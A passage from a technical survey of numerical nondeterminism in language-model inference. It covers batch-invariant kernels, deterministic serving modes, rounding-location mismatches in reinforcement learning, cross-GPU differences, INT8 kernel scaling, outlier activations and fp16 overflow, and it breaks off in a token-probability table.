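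Splitting a model across several GPUs with tensor parallelism adds another sum, because each GPU computes part of a matrix multiplication and the GPUs then add their partial results. The order of addition makes no difference with two GPUs, since a + b and b + a round to the same number, but it can with more. LMSYS reported that deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but would need further changes for more. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the batch also matters, because the backend chooses its method for this sum partly by how many bytes the GPUs send for that batch.

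Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee identical hidden states if the backend chooses among them based on the batch. Two kernels can each be batch-invariant but round the same sum differently, and the source code doesn't show whether they do. Xin and colleagues found that 18 configurations of one mixture-of-experts kernel gave bit-identical results on Qwen3-30B-A3B. But in attention heads with 64 channels, two tile widths gave different results for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

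They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of load, using SGLang's standard settings. Varying the load changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so most of the changes were not visible in the average score.

### What batch invariance costs

In early measurements, batch-invariant inference took about 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as normal inference. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B in 26 seconds using standard vLLM, 55 seconds using their first deterministic version, and 42 seconds using a better attention kernel. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang with its two faster attention backends.

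Xin and colleagues later measured much larger slowdowns on four GPUs. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes. Some of the highest ratios come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so waiting time kept growing. On a single GPU with Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang's deterministic mode caused a slowdown of 39% to 49%, close to the figure from LMSYS.

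These modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that let the batch affect the choice of kernel. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, its solver needed to fix only three of the 8,076 intermediate values in the selection program. A second program tunes the fixed values for the expected traffic. With this tuning, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard modes. Settings tuned for the wrong traffic could take up to 4.17 times as long as the right ones, because a fixed choice can't adapt to each batch.

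*CoRun* takes a simpler approach and pads batches to a fixed size during decoding, so the shape stays the same and the backend uses the same kernel each time. All these methods produce matching outputs only within one deployment, not across different types of GPU.

### Testing determinism beyond the batch

Other things on a server can vary besides its batches, so *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system. If the weights, number formats, hardware and software are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bitwise-identical logits at every output position that both reach, whatever other requests the server handles and however it uses its cache.

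The tests of the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang varied the batch, the chunk size and the use of cached prefixes. They also compared logits from decoding with logits from prefilling the same text all at once. The tests used two sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched exactly.

| Model and system | Batches | Chunks | Prefill and decoding | Cached prefixes |
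|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM with either kernel set | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang with FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang with Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vLLM with FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vLLM with Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SGLang with FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
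| Gemma-3-4B, SGLang with Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |
| Either model, Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to particular kernels. Some layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens. FA3 applies this window only if a length limit for the whole batch requires it, and it divides the computation differently when it does. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decoding, which explains why almost none of those pairs match.

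Xin and colleagues found both deterministic modes to be batch-invariant, but they tested other models and used FA3 throughout, so the results don't contradict theirs. A deterministic mode that works for one model and kernel set may fail for another.

Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built, fixes its kernels and tile sizes before it starts serving. A machine-checked proof shows that every cached key and value equals what the engine would get by recomputing the text from the beginning. A second program proves that the selected kernels perform the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever the batch or cache layout. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

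Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both systems' default modes. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU behave as specified, and it doesn't extend to other hardware, number formats, compiler versions or kernel settings.

### Where a computation rounds

Two backends that add in the same order can still differ in where they round. Suppose a backend applies an operation $f$ and then an operation $g$, and let $R$ stand for rounding to bf16. Two common ways to compute the result are

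$$R(g(R(f(x)))) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(g(f(x)))$$

Suppose two backends each compute $f$ and then $g$. In the first, one kernel computes $f$ and stores the result in bf16, and a second kernel reads it back to compute $g$. In the second, a single fused kernel computes both operations and keeps the intermediate result in fp32. Both outputs are in bf16, so you can't tell from the output format which backend rounded the intermediate result to bf16. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) call this a rounding-location mismatch in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*.

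For example, let $f$ add 0.003 to 1 and let $g$ multiply the result by 1.5. With separate kernels, 1.003 rounds to 1 in bf16 before the multiplication, so the final result is 1.5. A fused kernel multiplies 1.003 by 1.5 to get 1.5045, which rounds to 1.5078125. The two results are one bf16 spacing apart.

The same thing happens where a block's output joins the residual stream. Let $a$ be the unrounded sum of the old hidden state and the block's output:

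| | Stored in the residual stream | Input to the next block |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernels | $R(a)$ | $R(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(R(a)))$ |
| Fused kernel | $R(a)$ | $R(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a))$ |

The fused and unfused versions store the same value in the residual stream, but the fused kernel normalises the sum before rounding it. The next block can therefore receive a different input even when the stored hidden states are identical.

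### Mismatched rounding in reinforcement learning

Ke and colleagues studied these mismatches in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For speed, many systems generate the answers with vLLM, then use Hugging Face Transformers to recompute each token's probability and update the weights. The training method assumes that both backends assign the same probabilities. When they don't, the model learns from a slightly different model's answers.

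GRPO, the training method in these experiments, limits how far each update can move the token probabilities. It compares Hugging Face's probabilities before and after the update. Their ratio starts at exactly 1 even if vLLM computes different probabilities, so the limit doesn't correct the mismatch.

A first experiment changed only whether each backend compiled the model, which fuses some of its kernels. Training was stable when both backends compiled it or neither did, but collapsed when only one did. Turning off compilation in vLLM to match an uncompiled Hugging Face model restored stability without making either backend more precise, so agreement between the backends mattered more than precision.

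Ke and colleagues found three places in Qwen models where fusion changes where values are rounded. The first is the rotary-position path, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of channels in its queries and keys. The second is the multiplication inside the SwiGLU feed-forward block, and the third is the residual addition followed by RMSNorm. They kept the intermediate values at these places in fp32 in the Hugging Face implementation to match vLLM, and did not change the attention or matrix-multiplication kernels.

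To measure the effect, they generated 512 answers per model with vLLM and calculated

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log p_{\text{vLLM}}(a_t) - \log p_{\text{HF}}(a_t)\big]$$

where $a_t$ is a generated token and $N$ is the total number of tokens. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per token, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The table gives the values multiplied by 10,000.

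| Kept in fp32 by Hugging Face | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| Rotary-position path | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| Residual addition and RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

These differences are small for one token but add up over long answers. For the DeepSeek model, the log-probabilities of a whole answer differed by 3.65 on average, so vLLM typically assigned an answer about 38 times the probability that Hugging Face did.

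Matching all three places reduced the divergence by 25.5%, 9.1% and 12.5% in the three models. Ke and colleagues estimated each change's contribution by averaging its effect over every order in which the three could be applied. The rotary-position path accounted for 81.5%, 91.8% and 76.9% of the reduction, or between 8% and 21% of the original divergence. Most of the divergence remained, presumably because the backends still used different kernels and orders of addition.

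Even so, matching the rounding stabilized training when Ke and colleagues trained four Qwen-family models on mathematics problems. With the default backends, every model improved at first and then lost accuracy. Matching the rounding in all three places prevented this collapse in every model, and so did matching it in the rotary-position path alone. Training was also stable when both sides used the same Hugging Face code with batch-invariant kernels, which reduced the divergence to zero. They saw the same pattern when they trained the DeepSeek model on a second dataset.

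The result for Qwen3-1.7B is surprising because matching the rotary-position path lowered its divergence by only 3.4%. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places may affect the updates more than errors elsewhere. If so, average divergence is a poor predictor of training collapse. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics datasets, so other model designs may be sensitive to rounding in other places.

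Other experiments support the link between mismatch and collapse. In Thinking Machines' experiments, training collapsed when the mismatch was left uncorrected, but not when the two sides matched exactly. When Xin and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model with standard kernels, its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. With Detent, which made the two sides match bit for bit, the reward reached 0.843.

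Exact agreement added 18% to the time per token in that experiment. Matching the rotary-position path added 0.9% to 2.0% to the training computation, and matching all three places added 5.3% to 10.9%. These figures exclude the time spent generating answers, so the added computation is probably a smaller share of total training time.

### Differences between types of GPU

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) attribute differences between GPUs to rounding at kernel boundaries. They examined the machine instructions that an NVIDIA A100 executes when running a model in bf16. Most of the important kernels do their internal arithmetic in fp32, and the tensor cores accept bf16 inputs but add the products in fp32. The values lose most of their precision when a kernel writes its result to memory in bf16.

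Zhu and colleagues ran a model in fp32 but reduced the number of mantissa bits in the values at every kernel boundary. The more bits they kept, the fewer answers changed, and the answers became almost fully stable well before they kept all 23 bits.

The experiment shows that boundary rounding controls the size of the errors. But rounding alone can't make two GPUs produce different results, because equal values rounded at the same points remain equal. Adding numbers in a different order can create the initial difference, even in fp32. Suppose one GPU computes 1.0039061 and another computes 1.0039064. The midpoint between the bf16 values 1 and 1.0078125 is 1.00390625, so the first result rounds down and the second rounds up, which increases the difference from 0.0000003 to about 0.0078.

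Most pairs that close together round to the same number, but a few round to different numbers and end up a full spacing apart. If two results differ by $\delta$, the spacing is $h$, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, they round differently with probability $\delta/h$. Rounding therefore raises the mean squared difference from $\delta^2$ to $\delta h$, a factor of about 26,000 in this example. The size of the difference depends on both the order of addition and where rounding happens, so changing either one can reduce it.

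The assumption that values fall evenly within the gap doesn't hold everywhere. Ke and colleagues found strongly uneven patterns in rotary-position products, SwiGLU intermediates and residual sums. Rounding errors there may not average to zero, although Zhu and colleagues assume they do.

Computing in fp32 removes most of the boundary rounding, but it is slow because GPUs do their fastest matrix multiplications on 16-bit inputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed HEAL, which approximates fp32 in three steps:

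- It keeps the residual stream in fp32 and uses fp16 instead of bf16 inputs for matrix multiplications.
- It stores attention queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers, which for most tensors preserve more detail than fp16 in the same space.
- It represents each matrix-multiplication input as the sum of two fp16 numbers, a main part and a small correction, and multiplies both by the weights.

They tested the method on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs and AMD's MI300X. The flip rate in the next table is the share of answers that differed from those of an H100 running in fp32, averaged over the three GPUs. The times are for Qwen3-14B.

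| Method | Flip rate across five models | Time per token on A100 | H100 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8.0–16.5% | 108 ms | 42 ms | 55 ms |
| fp32 | 0–0.01% | 1,332 ms | 547 ms | 243 ms |
| HEAL, first step only | 1.2–2.4% | 121 ms | 48 ms | 60 ms |
| HEAL, first two steps | 0.7–1.3% | 130 ms | 54 ms | 78 ms |
| HEAL, all three steps | 0.06–0.10% | 236 ms | 92 ms | 117 ms |

HEAL's first step removes most of the flips and adds only 8% to 14% to the time per token. The full method slightly more than doubles the time per token, while fp32 increases it 4.4 to 13.1 times. HEAL makes the errors so small that they rarely change an answer, although it doesn't make the bits identical.

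The flip rates of 8% to 16.5% compare bf16 runs with one fp32 reference, so they don't measure how often two bf16 GPUs disagree with each other. Two GPUs that both match the reference must match each other, but two bf16 runs may also agree when both differ from it.

Zhu and colleagues found that errors grew roughly exponentially with depth and that some layers contributed far more than others. Fixing only the worst layers would not have been enough, because even 1% of the final bf16 mean squared error changed answers.

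### Swapping one 8-bit kernel for another

Integer arithmetic allows a cleaner test because integer sums are exact. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran 8-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in vLLM on a single RTX 4090 GPU. Chen varied only the vLLM kernel for the quantised matrix multiplications, using either one built with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library or one written in Triton.

With the 1.7B model, each kernel gave the same output after a restart, but none of 64 greedy continuations matched between the two kernels. None matched in two smaller tests of 8 and 16 prompts either.

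The integer sums can't explain the differences in hidden states. In these models the largest possible product is 128 × 127, or 16,256. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 132,104 such products, and the longest sum has 12,288 terms. Every partial sum is therefore exact, and the order of addition doesn't change the result. The largest sum Chen observed was 2,374,517, which is also small enough for fp32 to represent exactly.

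Kernels can still differ in the final step, where they multiply the integer sum $A$ by an activation scale $s_a$ and a weight scale $s_w$, then round to bf16. One kernel can compute $(A\,s_a)\,s_w$ and another $A\,(s_a s_w)$. For example, suppose $A = 123$, $s_a = 0.457$ and $s_w = 0.789$, rounding each product to three significant digits. The first order gives 56.2 and then 44.3, while the second gives a combined scale of 0.361 and then 44.4.

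In a real kernel the intermediate results are in fp32, so the two orders differ only slightly before the final rounding. They give different bf16 values only when the result lies very close to a midpoint. This fits what Chen found after recording the inputs to every quantised layer and feeding the same inputs to both kernels:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised layers | 196 | 252 |
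| Layers with identical outputs, original scales | 8 | 10 |
| Largest difference, in bf16 spacings | 1 | 1 |
| Layers with identical outputs, power-of-two scales | 196 | 252 |

With the original scales, only about five output values in a million differed. The power-of-two test works because multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent. Both orders then give the same result, unless a number is too large or too close to zero for the format.

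Chen also rounded the weight scales in the complete models to the nearest powers of two. The two kernels then produced identical text for all 8 prompts with the 1.7B model and all 16 with the 8B model. This is strong causal evidence, because removing the suspected source of the disagreement eliminated it. Different backends still disagreed, however, and SGLang matched vLLM on only one of eight prompts with the modified 1.7B model.

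In a second experiment, without exact sums, Chen compared two kernels that multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers and varied the number of products in each sum. As that number grew from 512 to 32,768, the share of outputs that differed rose from 8% to 53%, and the largest differences grew too. The INT8 kernels differed on between two and eight outputs per million, with no clear trend. The two series used different inputs and numbers of repeats, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the expected difference between rounded and exact sums.

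To see how the layer differences affected token predictions, Chen used teacher forcing, which feeds two runs the same fixed text so that an early difference in predicted tokens can't affect later ones. The two INT8 kernels produced different top next tokens at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%. Nearly all flips occurred where the logit margin was small. In the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, 34% of tokens flipped, and none flipped where the margin was above about 9. The margin predicted flips with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen flipped position had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 94% of the time.

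Even with the same kernel, 8.6% of tokens differed between generating the text step by step and processing it all at once. Power-of-two scales reduced this to 2.9%, and Chen could not identify what caused the remaining differences.

### Power-of-two scales in practice

The modified models in that experiment were unsuitable for normal use because their perplexity rose by 157%. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026), Chen found that the power-of-two scales had not caused this increase. The earlier experiment had changed the scales but kept integer weights computed for the old ones. Requantising the original weights with the new scales changed perplexity by +0.32% in the 1.7B model, −0.28% in the 8B model and +0.48% in a 14B model. The two kernels produced identical text for all eight prompts at each size.

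Power-of-two scales therefore make these two kernels agree with little effect on speed. The evidence so far covers one model family and one GPU. Chen measured speed only for the smallest model, where it changed by −9.6% to +1.4% during prefill and by less than 2% during decoding.

The same study shows why ordinary tests can't establish that two kernels are interchangeable. Chen deliberately added faults to a reference kernel and ran checks that allowed differences of one bf16 spacing. Five of the faults affected how the kernel applied the scales or rounded the output, and the checks missed four completely. Each of these faults moved an output by at most one spacing, which is as much as two correct kernels can differ. Chen therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the checks could decide whether kernels are interchangeable. With power-of-two scales, a test can instead require identical bits,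 and this stricter test caught the fifth fault, which made the kernel cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

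## Whether outlier channels make hosts disagree more

Outlier channels make hosts disagree outright when a value is too large for one host's number format. Below that limit, they can account for most of the raw distance between two hidden states, but there is little evidence that they make the rest of the computation diverge much faster.

### One bf16 step in Qwen3-8B

Chen, Tian and colleagues published a peak of 17,664 and a median of 3.14 at the same token for Qwen3-8B. The estimates below of rounding effects at that token are calculated from these figures, not measured. They assume a single spike among the model's 4,096 channels, with all other channels at a magnitude of 3.14 and all RMSNorm gains at 1.

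Between 16,384 and 32,768, neighbouring bf16 values are 128 apart, and 17,664 is exactly 138 × 128. Near 3.14, neighbouring values are 1/64 apart, or about 0.0156.

An update smaller than 64 therefore leaves the spike channel unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle blocks' updates to these channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, or between 18 and 177 here. A bf16 residual stream loses some of these updates and rounds others to 128. A host that keeps the residual stream in fp32, as HEAL does, retains nearly all of them. After ten updates of 50, the bf16 host would still hold 17,664, while the fp32 host would hold 18,164.

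Two bf16 hosts can also end up one step apart in the spike channel if their values before rounding fall on opposite sides of a midpoint. That step adds 128 to the spike channel's difference, far more than the other channels contribute to Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the other 4,095 channels were all one step apart too, their combined distance would be only about 1.0. To match the spike, each would have to differ by 2, nearly two-thirds of its value.

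This gives the size of a disagreement but not its frequency, which depends on where values fall between steps. Ke and colleagues found that residual sums are far from evenly spread.

### How much reaches the next block

Normalisation removes most of this difference before the next block. Increasing the spike by one step of 128 raises RMSNorm's divisor, the vector's root mean square, by only 0.72%. Each ordinary channel shrinks from about 0.01138 to 0.01129, little more than one bf16 step at that size. The spike channel stays at about 63.996 because the spike itself accounts for nearly all of the divisor.

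After RMSNorm, the one-step disagreement in the spike produces a distance of 0.0052. If all the other channels disagreed by one step instead, the distance would be 0.0036. RMSNorm therefore reduces the ratio from 128:1 in the residual stream to 1.4:1.

A second spike channel weakens this effect. If it holds 8,832 on both hosts while the first differs by one step between them, the ratio between the two spikes also differs. The normalised vectors are then about 0.29% of their length apart, compared with 0.008% for a single spike. This is still within the range that ordinary bf16 rounding can produce.

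Outliers do more damage in quantisation than in bf16 because ordinary values share the outlier's scale when quantised. In bf16, every number has its own exponent, so a spike of 17,664 doesn't make the values in other channels less precise. Rotation helps quantisation but would be harmful in bf16. It would spread the spike over 4,096 channels, putting about 276 in each, and bf16 values of that size are 2 apart. The typical rounding error in an ordinary value would rise from about 0.14% of its size to 18%.

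Persistent outlier channels are large at nearly every token, so they have more chances to increase the difference between hosts. Dettmers and colleagues found six such channels in the inputs to matrix multiplications, with values around −40, where the bf16 step is 0.25. For values just above 1, the step is 0.0078. If two hosts differed by one step in each of 4,096 channels, and all but the six outliers held values just above 1, the Euclidean distance would be 0.61 from the outliers alone and 0.50 from the other channels alone. The distance across all channels would be 0.79, a little under 60% more than without the outliers.

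The rounding error would not rise relative to the length of the whole vector. But a persistent outlier channel holds mostly a constant offset, so its rounding error can add noise while the channel carries comparatively little information about the text. Outliers could plausibly make unquantised hosts disagree more in this way, though the size of the effect depends on the weights applied to those channels.

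### What remains after the spike is cancelled

In Qwen3-8B, blocks 70 and 72 together cancel the spike. If a single block cancelled it and wrote its output in bf16, that output would be a multiple of 128, like the spike itself. The channel would then end at a multiple of 128, possibly 0, and the smaller updates from the middle blocks would be lost. When two blocks share the cancellation, the remainder can be finer because bf16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes.

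A one-step difference between hosts can remain after the cancellation. The cancelling block receives nearly the same normalised input on both hosts, so it subtracts nearly the same amount from 17,664 on one and 17,792 on the other, leaving 0 on the first and 128 on the second. Without the spike, normalisation no longer hides this difference. If the other channels are still at 3.14, the vector's length is 201 on the first host and 238 on the second, so after normalisation the second host's ordinary channels are 16% smaller than the first's.

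This has limited consequences because it happens only at spike tokens. The spike token is usually the first token of the prompt, and a system generating an answer discards the model's prediction there. The leftover can affect later tokens only through attention blocks after the cancellation. In Qwen3-8B, the cancellation happens at block 70, and the only later attention block is block 71.

The cancellation may also be quite accurate. In Raman and colleagues' averages for LLaMA3.1-8B, it leaves a remainder of only 0.75, less than the gap of 2 between adjacent bf16 values at that spike's size. But averages can hide larger remainders in individual texts. A direct test would record the spike channels at the first token on two hosts, before and after the cancellation.

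### Overflow in fp16

Large activations most clearly make hosts disagree when they overflow. Of the 24 main checkpoints surveyed by Chen, Tian and colleagues, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-4B have published peaks above fp16's limit of 65,504, with Gemma-3-4B reaching 245,760. The highest peak among the other checkpoints is gpt-oss-20b's, at about two-thirds of the limit.

One overflow can ruin the entire output. If a channel becomes infinite, the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by is also infinite. This division turns the finite channels into zero and the infinite channel into NaN (not a number). The next matrix multiplication includes that channel in every sum, so all its outputs become NaN, and attention spreads the NaNs to later tokens.

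Khatri's fp16 run of Gemma-3-4B fits this account. The hidden states were finite at block 3, but every one recorded at blocks 17, 26 and 34 was "not a number". Khatri cites community reports that the cause is Gemma's embedding scaling combined with large normalisation weights.

Daniel and Michael (2025), who develop the fine-tuning package Unsloth, ran into the same problem. *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* reports that activations in all Gemma 3 sizes from 1B to 27B exceed the fp16 limit. The failure affects older GPUs such as NVIDIA's T4 and V100, whose tensor cores support fp16 but not bf16. Unsloth works around it by multiplying matrices in fp16, storing intermediate activations in bf16 and doing most other operations in fp32.

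In *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16*, a user named LBJ6666 reported that the larger Gemma 3 models produced repetitive output on such GPUs, while the 1B model's output was normal. This doesn't quite match Daniel and Michael's account, but they were describing mixed-precision fine-tuning, and the user was only generating text. Google replied that Gemma-3-4B worked on a T4 in bf16, and attributed the problem to fp16's smaller range. The same weights therefore worked or failed on the same type of GPU depending on the number format.

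Khatri cites a July 2020 issue report of the problem in T5, a Google model for tasks such as translation and summarisation that predates Gemma. Hugging Face's *T5 fp16 issue is fixed* explains that the last matrix multiplication in a feed-forward block produced infinities, which the next normalisation turned into "not a number". Some of the larger versions also produced infinities where the attention output was added to the hidden state. T5-small was the only version that worked in fp16.

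The fix clips hidden states to ±64,504 whenever they contain an infinity. Hugging Face then compared fp16 and fp32 on news summaries using ROUGE-2, a score based on the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. T5-base scored 18.37 in fp16 and 18.39 in fp32, and T5-large scored 19.27 in fp16 and 19.23 in fp32.

This comes close to the natural test of whether outliers cause disagreement, because clipping shrank only the largest values and left the weights and the two formats unchanged. The fp16 models produced no usable output until clipping was added, after which the two formats' scores nearly matched. The test compared scores rather than hidden states, so smaller numerical differences may have remained.

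After the fix, users still got "not a number" values from several T5 models. One user traced the failure to mixed-precision training, in which the residual addition returns fp32 values. The code clips only fp16 values, so it left these unclipped. A later reply recommended using bf16 instead.

Gemma 4 has similar problems. *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability* (danielhanchen, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on two small versions crashed at the second step in fp16 but not in bf16. *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) describes an overflow outside the language model's residual stream, in the part of the larger models that processes images. The model multiplies the pooled image features by the square root of their width before standardising them, and the product exceeds the fp16 limit.

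Values overflow in fp16 only when they exceed its limit, and below that limit its finer spacing is an advantage. Qwen3-8B's peak of 17,664 fits in fp16, where the spacing between values of that size is 16, compared with 128 in bf16. When Khatri changed only the batch size, Qwen3-8B's hidden states changed about one-eighth as much in fp16 as in bf16, which is consistent with fp16's three extra mantissa bits. The best 16-bit format for agreement between hosts therefore depends on the model.

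### Measurements below the overflow limit

Khatri compared hidden states across batch sizes and number formats and found little sign that large vectors diverge more. A vector's norm and the length of the text together explained only about 5% of the variation in the size of the difference relative to that norm (median R² of 0.05). The differences grew by only about 1% per block, and deeper blocks were about 1.6 times as noisy as block 3.

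Outliers could still contribute to the disagreement between hosts despite the weak relationship with vector length. Rounding error grows roughly in proportion to the value being rounded, so the relative difference stays the same even if outliers account for most of both the error and the length.

Another limitation is that Khatri recorded only the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens, few of which are likely to be spike tokens. A full stop at the end of a prompt might be one in some models, but Khatri doesn't separate such cases. The results are therefore better evidence about persistent outlier channels than about spikes.

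The slow growth with depth seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that errors grew roughly exponentially. They compared low-precision runs with an fp32 run layer by layer, using teacher forcing. The two findings may be compatible if Zhu and colleagues measured absolute error, as their use of mean squared error suggests. The hidden state's magnitude usually grows with depth, so absolute error can rise quickly while relative error hardly changes.

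The rounding experiment by Ke and colleagues came closer to an intervention. It let RMSNorm read the unrounded residual sum, so that rounding a large channel no longer affected the normalisation. This change accounted for 9.9% to 37.4% of the total improvement, or only about 1% to 5% of the original divergence between the backends. Such a small effect suggests that rounding large residual values just before normalisation was not the main cause of the divergence.

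Ke and colleagues' experiment is a limited test of outliers. They still stored the residual stream in bf16, so earlier rounding errors remained. The rotary-position path, which mattered most, may also contain outliers. The attention key channel that Dong, Li and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B reaches about 155, where adjacent bf16 values are 1 apart. Ke and colleagues changed the whole path at once, so their result doesn't show how much such channels contribute.

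### A failed prediction about gradient errors

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (November 2026), Lu and Ni tested a specific guess about massive activations and found it wrong. Their method predicts how much quantisation will change a model's output probabilities. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. A backward pass computes these gradients from the last layer to the first.

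With Qwen3-8B, bf16 and fp32 gradients gave similar predictions for most texts but very different ones for a few. In the worst case, the bf16 prediction was more than 1,200 times too large. Lu and Ni suspected that massive activations were introducing the error, so they traced four of those texts through the backward pass. The error was not concentrated on the token with the largest activation in any of the four.

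Most of the error arose in the lower half of the network. Running the backward pass in fp32 for layers 0 to 15 cut the error near the input to 1.7% of its previous size, while using fp32 only in the upper layers left 96% of it. Across the four texts, the error jumped by a factor of 4.4 to 11.8 at layer 15, but it did not jump there in two ordinary texts used for comparison.

A weaker link is still possible. OLMo-2-7B, whose largest activation is only 171 times the median, had no such failures, while Lu and Ni measured a ratio of about 34,656 in Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish a cause. Errors can also move between tokens through attention, so the token with the most error may not be where the error began. Inference has no backward pass, so the result is more relevant to training than to differences between hosts that generate text.

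The same paper describes a mismatch between quantised and unquantised models that does depend on very few channels. When Lu and Ni rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, one matrix in the last layer caused nearly all of the change in output probabilities. Two of that matrix's 25,600 input channels accounted for most of the change that their standard estimate had missed. The weight statistics didn't support their prediction that outlier weights were stretching the scale and pushing many small weights to zero. A few channels can therefore dominate a mismatch even when their weights aren't unusually large.

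### How outliers distort distance measures

Comparisons of hidden states can mislead when a few channels are much larger than the rest, as Timkey and van Schijndel described in 2021. Euclidean distance exaggerates differences in the large channels. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, can hide differences in all the other channels.

The next table shows four measures for the Qwen3-8B example. Each row is a hypothetical difference between two hosts at a token with one spike of 17,664.

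| Difference between the hosts | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after RMSNorm | Median channel difference, in steps of 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike one step apart | 128 | 1.0000 | 0.005 | 0 |
| All other channels one step apart | 1.0 | 1.0000 | 0.004 | 1 |
| All other channels reversed in sign | 402 | 0.9997 | 1.46 | 402 |

In the last row, the cosine similarity is still 0.9997 even though every channel except the spike has the wrong sign. A high cosine similarity between two hosts is therefore weak evidence that they agree on any channel other than the spike.

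In real models, too, the choice of measure can change which model appears more stable. When Khatri changed the batch size in bf16, Gemma-3-4B's hidden states moved by 0.49% of their length and Qwen3-8B's by 1.0%, which makes Gemma about twice as stable. But a typical channel moved by four bf16 steps in Gemma and three in Qwen, which makes Gemma slightly less stable. Large channels that match across runs would produce this pattern, because they add to the vector's length without adding to the difference. The models also differ in other ways, so outliers may not be the whole explanation.

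Khatri saw a similar effect with the Procrustes residual, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of hidden states to fit another as closely as possible. From block 3 to the last block, the residual grew by a factor of 2.1, while the relative difference of individual vectors grew by a factor of 1.5. Khatri attributes the residual's faster growth to a few large channels whose values grow with depth.

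A single spike can dominate the squared distance even after averaging over tokens. If every channel at every token in a 4,000-token text differs by 0.0078, the bf16 step just above 1, these 16 million differences together add 1,000 to the squared distance. One spike that differs by a single bf16 step, which is 128 at its size, adds 16,384.

Comparing channels separately avoids this, especially if each difference is given in steps or as a share of the channel's usual variation. A median over channels shows whether ordinary channels agree, and the spike channels can be listed separately. Standardising each channel, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, works well for persistent channels because it removes their constant offset.

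Standardising is less suitable for massive activations. If a channel's value is 17,664 at one token in 3,900 and about 3 at the others, its standard deviation is about 283. Dividing by 283 makes differences at ordinary tokens very small, so spike tokens need separate statistics.

Comparing the vectors after RMSNorm, with its learned gains included, measures the difference in what the next block receives. This removes the exaggerated effect of a one-step difference in the spike, but the spike still dominates the normalised vector. In the table's last row, all the other channels have the wrong sign, yet the distance of 1.46 is only 2.3% of the vector's length of 64. At spike tokens, the ordinary channels therefore need a separate comparison even after normalisation.

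## How small numerical differences change text and test scores

A rounding difference affects a model's text only when it changes which token the model picks. The model then generates every later token from different text, so a change in the last digit of one logit can lead to a different answer. Average scores on large tests usually change little, while scores on small tests can change by many points. The largest gaps between backends come from hidden settings and software faults, which need different fixes from rounding differences.

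### How one logit changes the rest of the text

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two bf16 runs on the same question with greedy decoding. The texts were identical up to one point, where the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The five likeliest tokens at that point had these probabilities:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
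| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

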